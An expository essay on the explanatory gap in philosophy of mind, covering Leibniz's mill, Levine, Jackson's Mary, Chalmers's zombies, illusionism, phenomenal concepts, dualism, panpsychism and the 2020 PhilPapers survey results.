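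Dennett replied that scientists have discovered that parts of the brain do things very like believing and deciding, in a simplified form. According to *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), a review of the debate, he regards extending the words to these activities as progress. Engineers extended a word in the same way when they began to say that computers have memories. Dennett's reply works if the simplified activities explain the full ones, but not if using the word "believes" tacitly assumes what needed explaining.

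Searle accused Bennett and Hacker of confusing the evidence for a mental state with the state itself. People learn to use the word "pain" by watching others wince and cry out, but someone paralysed can be in pain without showing it. If a pain is a process in the brain, it can exist there even though brains do not wince. Searle could say that a person feels pain because of what happens in her brain without claiming that the brain feels it.

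In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) say they were clarifying the concepts neuroscientists use, not offering a rival theory of the brain. Dennett and Searle both doubt that philosophy and science separate so neatly. *The Nonsense View*, a later book chapter, argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards and notes that neuroscientists who know of it have not accepted it.

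Even if Bennett and Hacker are right about the words, it does not follow that anything is missing from a brain. Only a whole bird flies, but its wings and muscles still explain how it does so. In the same way, neurons could explain why a person sees red although no neuron, and no brain, sees anything. The objection is a bigger problem for the single-neuron theory, which requires an individual cell to have the experience. Edwards and Somov could follow Dennett's reply and extend the word "experience" to a cell, but a simplified form of experience would not be enough, because they want to account for a person's full experience.

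## Whether a complete account of the neurons would explain experience

A bird's wings and muscles explain its flight because flying is a movement, and the movements of the parts add up to it. Some philosophers argue that experience can't be explained in a similar way. On their view, someone who knew what every neuron in a brain was doing, and how each affected the others, would still not know why any of it felt like something. The apparent failure of any physical account to show why experience accompanies a brain process is called the explanatory gap.

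### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz gave an early version of this argument in *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, they would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that explained a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, which he called a monad.

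Enlarging the machine answers the objection that its workings are too small to see. The argument also does not depend on the parts being simple. Leibniz thought a living body was infinitely complex, a machine whose parts are themselves machines, and so on without end, but he still denied that its workings could explain perception.

Scholars disagree about how Leibniz's mill example supports his conclusion. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, notes that some readers take it as an argument about what mechanisms can explain, and others as an argument from the unity of the person who perceives. *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think* instead traces the argument to the idea that perception is active and matter is passive. Most later philosophers have been interested in the point about explanation.

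The argument as it stands is not convincing, because a visitor can see every part of a mechanism and not understand what it does. Someone walking through a giant copy of the chip that ran *Donkey Kong* would see transistors switching on and off but would not see the gorilla. The chip would still be complete, and the visitor would only need to learn how the switching controls the screen.

### Searle's water

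Searle made a similar reply in his 1983 book *Intentionality*, in a passage that Tallis quotes in an essay for The New Atlantis. Searle argued that a visitor among water molecules would also find only pieces pushing one another, and nothing that explained why water is liquid. He thought this visitor would be looking at the wrong level, since no single molecule is liquid, just as no single neuron sees. He added that someone who knew the principles governing the molecules could infer from their movements that the water was liquid, and that someone who knew the principles governing the brain could likewise infer that it was in a state of thirst.

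Tallis also objects that a change of scale presupposes an observer. He argues that Searle compares two appearances of the same stuff, but needed to explain how nerve impulses, which have no appearance until someone observes them, could themselves be an appearance. One reply is that water pours whether or not anyone is watching. Tallis answers that a large collection of molecules also pours, so the example shows only that a thing can differ from one of its parts, which he considers trivially true.

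Tallis is right that this trivial truth does not explain experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* describes the philosopher Galen Strawson's contrast between liquidity and experience. Molecules that slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice make up a liquid. Shape, size, charge and motion are enough to describe both the molecules and the flow, so we can understand how one leads to the other, but nobody can yet explain how nerve impulses lead to the feeling of thirst. Searle's observer could infer thirst only by already knowing which brain states go with it.

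Tallis also complains that inferring that a brain is thirsty is different from feeling thirst. This is true but unfair to Searle, because an explanation need not reproduce what it explains, just as a doctor can understand a fever without having one.

### Levine's explanatory gap

Levine (1983) introduced the term "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia*, reworking an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke about C-fibres. These nerve fibres carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever neural state turns out to go with pain.

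Kripke argued that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else. Heat without moving molecules may seem possible, but people who imagine it are really imagining something else that causes the same sensation. Nobody can explain away pain without C-fibres like that, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. Levine drew a weaker conclusion:

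1. Learning that heat is the motion of molecules explains heat completely, because it shows how heat does everything we associate with it, such as making mercury expand.
2. Learning that pain is the firing of C-fibres would similarly explain what pain does, such as making someone pull away from a sharp object.
3. But the way pain feels is also part of our concept of pain, and nothing about C-fibre firing makes it fit that feeling better than some other feeling.
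4. So even if pain is C-fibre firing, knowing this does not explain why pain feels the way it does.

Levine said this does not show that materialism is false. Pain might be C-fibre firing even though nobody can understand why that firing feels like pain.

One response is that some facts have no explanation. Levine was not bothered that physicists, as he had heard, cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic. But he thought such unexplained facts belong to fundamental physics. Experience seems to occur only in highly organised systems, and it would be odd for a basic fact to first appear there. On this reasoning, the complexity of brains makes it harder to accept that experience has no explanation.

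The gap also makes it hard to know which neural state pain is. Levine imagined aliens with a hydraulic nervous system who, when certain valves open, behave exactly as people in pain do. If pain is C-fibre firing, the aliens feel no pain, but if pain is either C-fibre firing or the opening of those valves, they do. Levine could not see what evidence would decide between these claims.

### Jackson's Mary

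Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, used the gap to argue that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical, is false. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room. Using a black-and-white television, she learns every physical fact about what happens when people see colours. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument runs as follows:

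1. Before leaving, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour vision.
2. When she sees red for the first time, she learns something about what seeing red is like.
3. So there was a fact about colour vision that she did not know.
4. So some facts are not physical, and physicalism is false.

Jackson's less famous example is Fred, who can sort ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one. Scientists could find out exactly how his eyes and brain tell the tomatoes apart and still not know what the extra colour looks like. Jackson supposed that surgeons found a way to give other people Fred's visual system. People would be excited to discover what Fred had been seeing, which suggests that they had not learned it from the complete physical account.

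### Chalmers's zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is a being that is physically identical to a conscious person, molecule for molecule, but has no experience. It winces and says that its toe hurts, but feels nothing. Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, sets out an argument that requires only that they could have existed:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the idea of one contains no contradiction, even after careful thought.
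2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible, meaning that there could have been a universe containing them, perhaps one with different laws of nature.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

The third step compares experience with ordinary physical things. The positions and movements of the molecules in a glass of water determine whether the water is liquid. If experience were physical in the same way, all the physical facts together would determine who has experiences. A universe with the same physical facts as ours but no experience would show that experience is something beyond those facts.

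Chalmers points out that his argument and Jackson's have the same structure. Each starts with a gap in what people can know or conceive and infers a gap in what exists. Levine accepted the first gap but did not infer the second. Jackson did not want to start from zombies, because some people sincerely deny that zombies are possible. He thought it was harder to deny that Mary learns something.

### Why more complex neurons would not help

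None of these arguments depends on neurons being simple. Mary knows about every dendrite, calcium spike and NMDA receptor in the visual system, and a zombie has all of them. Levine could ask the same question about the most elaborate pattern of activity a brain can produce as he asks about the firing of C-fibres. Polger and Sufka note that the puzzle can be repeated for every brain process and every sensation.

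Chalmers argues that physical accounts explain only structure and function, meaning how things are arranged in space and time and what they do. Describing a more complicated neuron adds only more structure and function to the account. The same reasoning applies to glia, electric fields and microtubules, so anyone who accepts it should not expect to explain experience by finding that one of these matters as well.

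People who doubt the neurons-alone view because a neuron seems as simple as a switch have reason to reconsider once they learn what dendrites do, but this doesn't address doubts based on the Mary thought experiment. To answer those, a defender of the view has to find a flaw in the arguments behind them.

### Denying that there is a gap

Some physicalists say that Mary learns no new fact. The philosophers David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that she instead gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles gains an ability, rather than a new fact, when they first ride one. However, Mary seems to learn something that could be true or false. For example, she might think that seeing a tomato has been like *this* for other people all along, and she could be wrong.

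Dennett thought that people misjudge the story because they imagine Mary knowing a great deal instead of everything. In his version, her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object. She spots the trick at once, because she had worked out exactly how yellow and blue things would affect her. This shows that the story can end differently, but it doesn't explain how she could work out what blue looks like from facts about neurons, which Jackson's supporters think is impossible.

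A more radical reply is illusionism. According to The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness*, the philosopher Keith Frankish argues that people systematically misrepresent their experiences as having felt qualities. On this view, the brain tracks its own activity in a simplified way, which makes a complicated process seem like a simple, private glow of redness. Since the glow doesn't exist, neuroscience would only have to explain why people are so sure it does, which is a question about judgements and behaviour.

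Dennett compared belief in a special problem of consciousness to vitalism, the old belief that living things need a non-physical force. Biologists explained growth and reproduction one mechanism at a time, until the force was no longer needed to explain anything. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform the functions of life, and discovering the mechanisms settled that. He asks why experience accompanies functions that he agrees neurons can perform. Dennett rejected this question. According to Reducing Suffering, he and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that even asking how neurons give rise to felt qualities assumes that consciousness is more than the brain's functions.

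Illusionism is hard to accept because it denies something that seems more certain than any theory. A straight stick in water really does look bent, though it isn't. But if a pain seems to hurt, that seems to be enough for it to hurt. Illusionists answer that the brain can represent a pain as hurting even if nothing has the quality it represents. If they are right, a complete account of the neurons would leave nothing about experience unexplained. But many people feel that such an account would be about something other than experience.

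Tallis argues that illusionists must still explain, from the neurons alone, why some brain activity produces the illusion and most does not. This demand is fair, but illusionists have a better chance of meeting it than of meeting Levine's, because they need to find the activity that makes people believe they have felt qualities, and science can investigate the causes of beliefs.

### Accepting the gap but not the conclusion

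Other physicalists accept that zombies are conceivable and that the gap may never close, but deny that this shows anything non-physical exists. They point out that chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, because nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of "water". People can imagine water being some other substance, but if it is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Pain and neural activity may likewise be one thing, even though nobody can derive one from the other.

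The philosopher David Papineau adds that an identity does not need an explanation. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask for evidence, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Papineau's evidence that pain is physical resembles Kim's argument. Bodily movements seem to have complete physical causes, so there would be nothing left for a non-physical pain to cause.

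Chalmers argues that water is a poor precedent for identifying experience with brain activity. Someone who knew all the physical facts, including which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain, could work out that water is H₂O, but apparently could not work out how pain feels from all the physical facts about a brain. The physicalist therefore has to accept an identity that can't be worked out from any other facts. Elsewhere in science, facts that nothing else implies are basic laws, and Chalmers thinks the link between brains and experience should be treated as one.

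Papineau and others reply that the gap is in our concepts. People usually think about pain by feeling it or by imagining it, which is a little like feeling it. Thinking about C-fibres involves neither. So a description of C-fibres seems to leave the pain out, even if both thoughts are about the same thing. On this account, Mary gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew. She is like someone who knows that Clemens wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and then learns to call him Twain.

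In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) presents a dilemma for this reply. Suppose that some feature of human psychology, C, explains why people find a gap. If we can conceive of beings physically identical to us who lack C, then C is as hard to explain physically as experience. If we cannot, then zombies, which are physically identical to us but have no experiences, also have C. In that case C cannot explain how we know what our experiences are like, because zombies have C without any such knowledge.

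Defenders of the reply can accept the second option and say that they only need to explain why people *find* a gap, which zombies would also report. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to show that the gap is no evidence against physicalism, but it does not give the explanation Levine asked for. Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* reports his view that such replies move the problem to people's direct acquaintance with their own experience, which is equally hard to explain. A physicalist of this type can still claim that experience is neural activity, but has to give up hope of understanding why a given activity is a given experience.

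A more optimistic group expects the gap to close as science advances. They can point out that people in 1700 lacked the concepts to understand how a magnet works. Chalmers answers that new discoveries will still be about structure and function. If that is true of every possible physical theory, scientific progress will not close the gap. But nobody knows what concepts a future science will have, so the optimists' hope cannot yet be tested.

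### Dualism and its price

Dualists accept the conclusion that experience is not physical. Some also believe that experience and the brain affect each other, so they have to assume, like defenders of strong emergence, that there are undetected influences on neurons.

Other dualists accept that the felt qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world, a view Jackson defended in 1982. When a fist moves across the screen in a Western and a head jerks back, the projector and film produce both images, although the fist seems to move the head. Similarly, the same brain activity could cause both the hurtfulness of a pain and the cry that follows. In that case the hurtfulness would not cause the cry, and felt qualities would not have caused Jackson to write about them.

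Jackson later gave up the view, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he found no reason to think that Mary learns anything new about how things are. He now holds that experiences only represent the world as being a certain way.

Dualism doesn't close the explanatory gap by itself either. Paul Churchland objected that Mary could attend lectures on souls as well as neurons and still be surprised when she first saw a red tomato. A dualist can answer that no lecture could convey every fact about experience. But this answer treats experience as basic, as Chalmers does with his laws, and so doesn't explain it in terms of anything else.

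### Panpsychism and the combination problem

Panpsychists also treat experience as basic, but as part of the physical world. They believe that at least some fundamental things, such as electrons, have extremely simple experiences. They need not believe that electrons think, or that a rock as a whole is conscious.

One of the main arguments for panpsychism goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Physics describes what an electron does, such as repelling other electrons, but not what it is in itself. Panpsychists propose that its inner nature is a form of experience. Experience would then be the nature of the things that do the causing, so it would not compete with physical causes. On this view neurons might account for experience, but neuroscience's descriptions of them would leave out their inner nature.

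Panpsychists accept the conscious particles that Clarke rejected, but then have to explain how billions of tiny subjects could make up one person. This is called the combination problem, and it comes from James's objection to adding up feelings.

The philosopher Philip Goff, himself a panpsychist, used the zombie argument against this claim. He described a being physically identical to a person, in which every particle has its own simple experience but the whole has none. This being seems as conceivable as an ordinary zombie. If conceivability shows that physical facts are not enough for a person's experience, it seems to show that particles' experiences are not enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further difficulty, the palette problem. Physics has only a few basic properties, and it is hard to see how so few could produce every colour, smell and pain.

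Some panpsychists, including William Seager and Hedda Hassel Mørch, suggest that the small experiences fuse into a large one and stop existing separately. But a mind formed this way should make some detectable difference to the brain, and nobody has found such a difference. Other panpsychists start with a conscious universe and try to explain how it contains separate people. Panpsychists generally agree that they do not yet have a fully adequate solution.

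The question of how parts make up a whole is harder for experience than for computation. Threshold units can together compute what none of them can compute alone, and anyone can check each step. There is no comparable way to check how one experience could consist of others.

### How philosophers divide

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers answered questions about many of these positions. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* gives the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and the number who answered each question ranged from 998 to 1,733.

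| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32%, other 17% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30%, other 8% |
| What are zombies? | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but not possible 37%, metaphysically possible 24%, other 24% |
| Which view of consciousness is right? | Functionalism 33%, dualism 22%, identity theory 13%, panpsychism 8%, eliminativism 5%, other 29% |

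The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the question of why the brain's functions come with experience at all. Eliminativism, the option closest to illusionism, is the view that consciousness, as philosophers usually describe it, does not exist.

Only 2 per cent of respondents thought that any particles are conscious and 89 per cent rejected the idea, yet 8 per cent favoured panpsychism. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism remains the majority view but only just* (2021) suggests that people were thinking of the neural correlates of consciousness when they answered the question about particles, and of the best solution to the hard problem when they answered the one about panpsychism. Panpsychism was not an option in the 2009 survey.

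More philosophers accepted the hard problem than rejected physicalism, so a good number must think that the problem is real but the mind is still physical. The most common answer about zombies fits this view, since it accepts Chalmers's first step, that zombies are conceivable, but rejects his second, that they are therefore possible.
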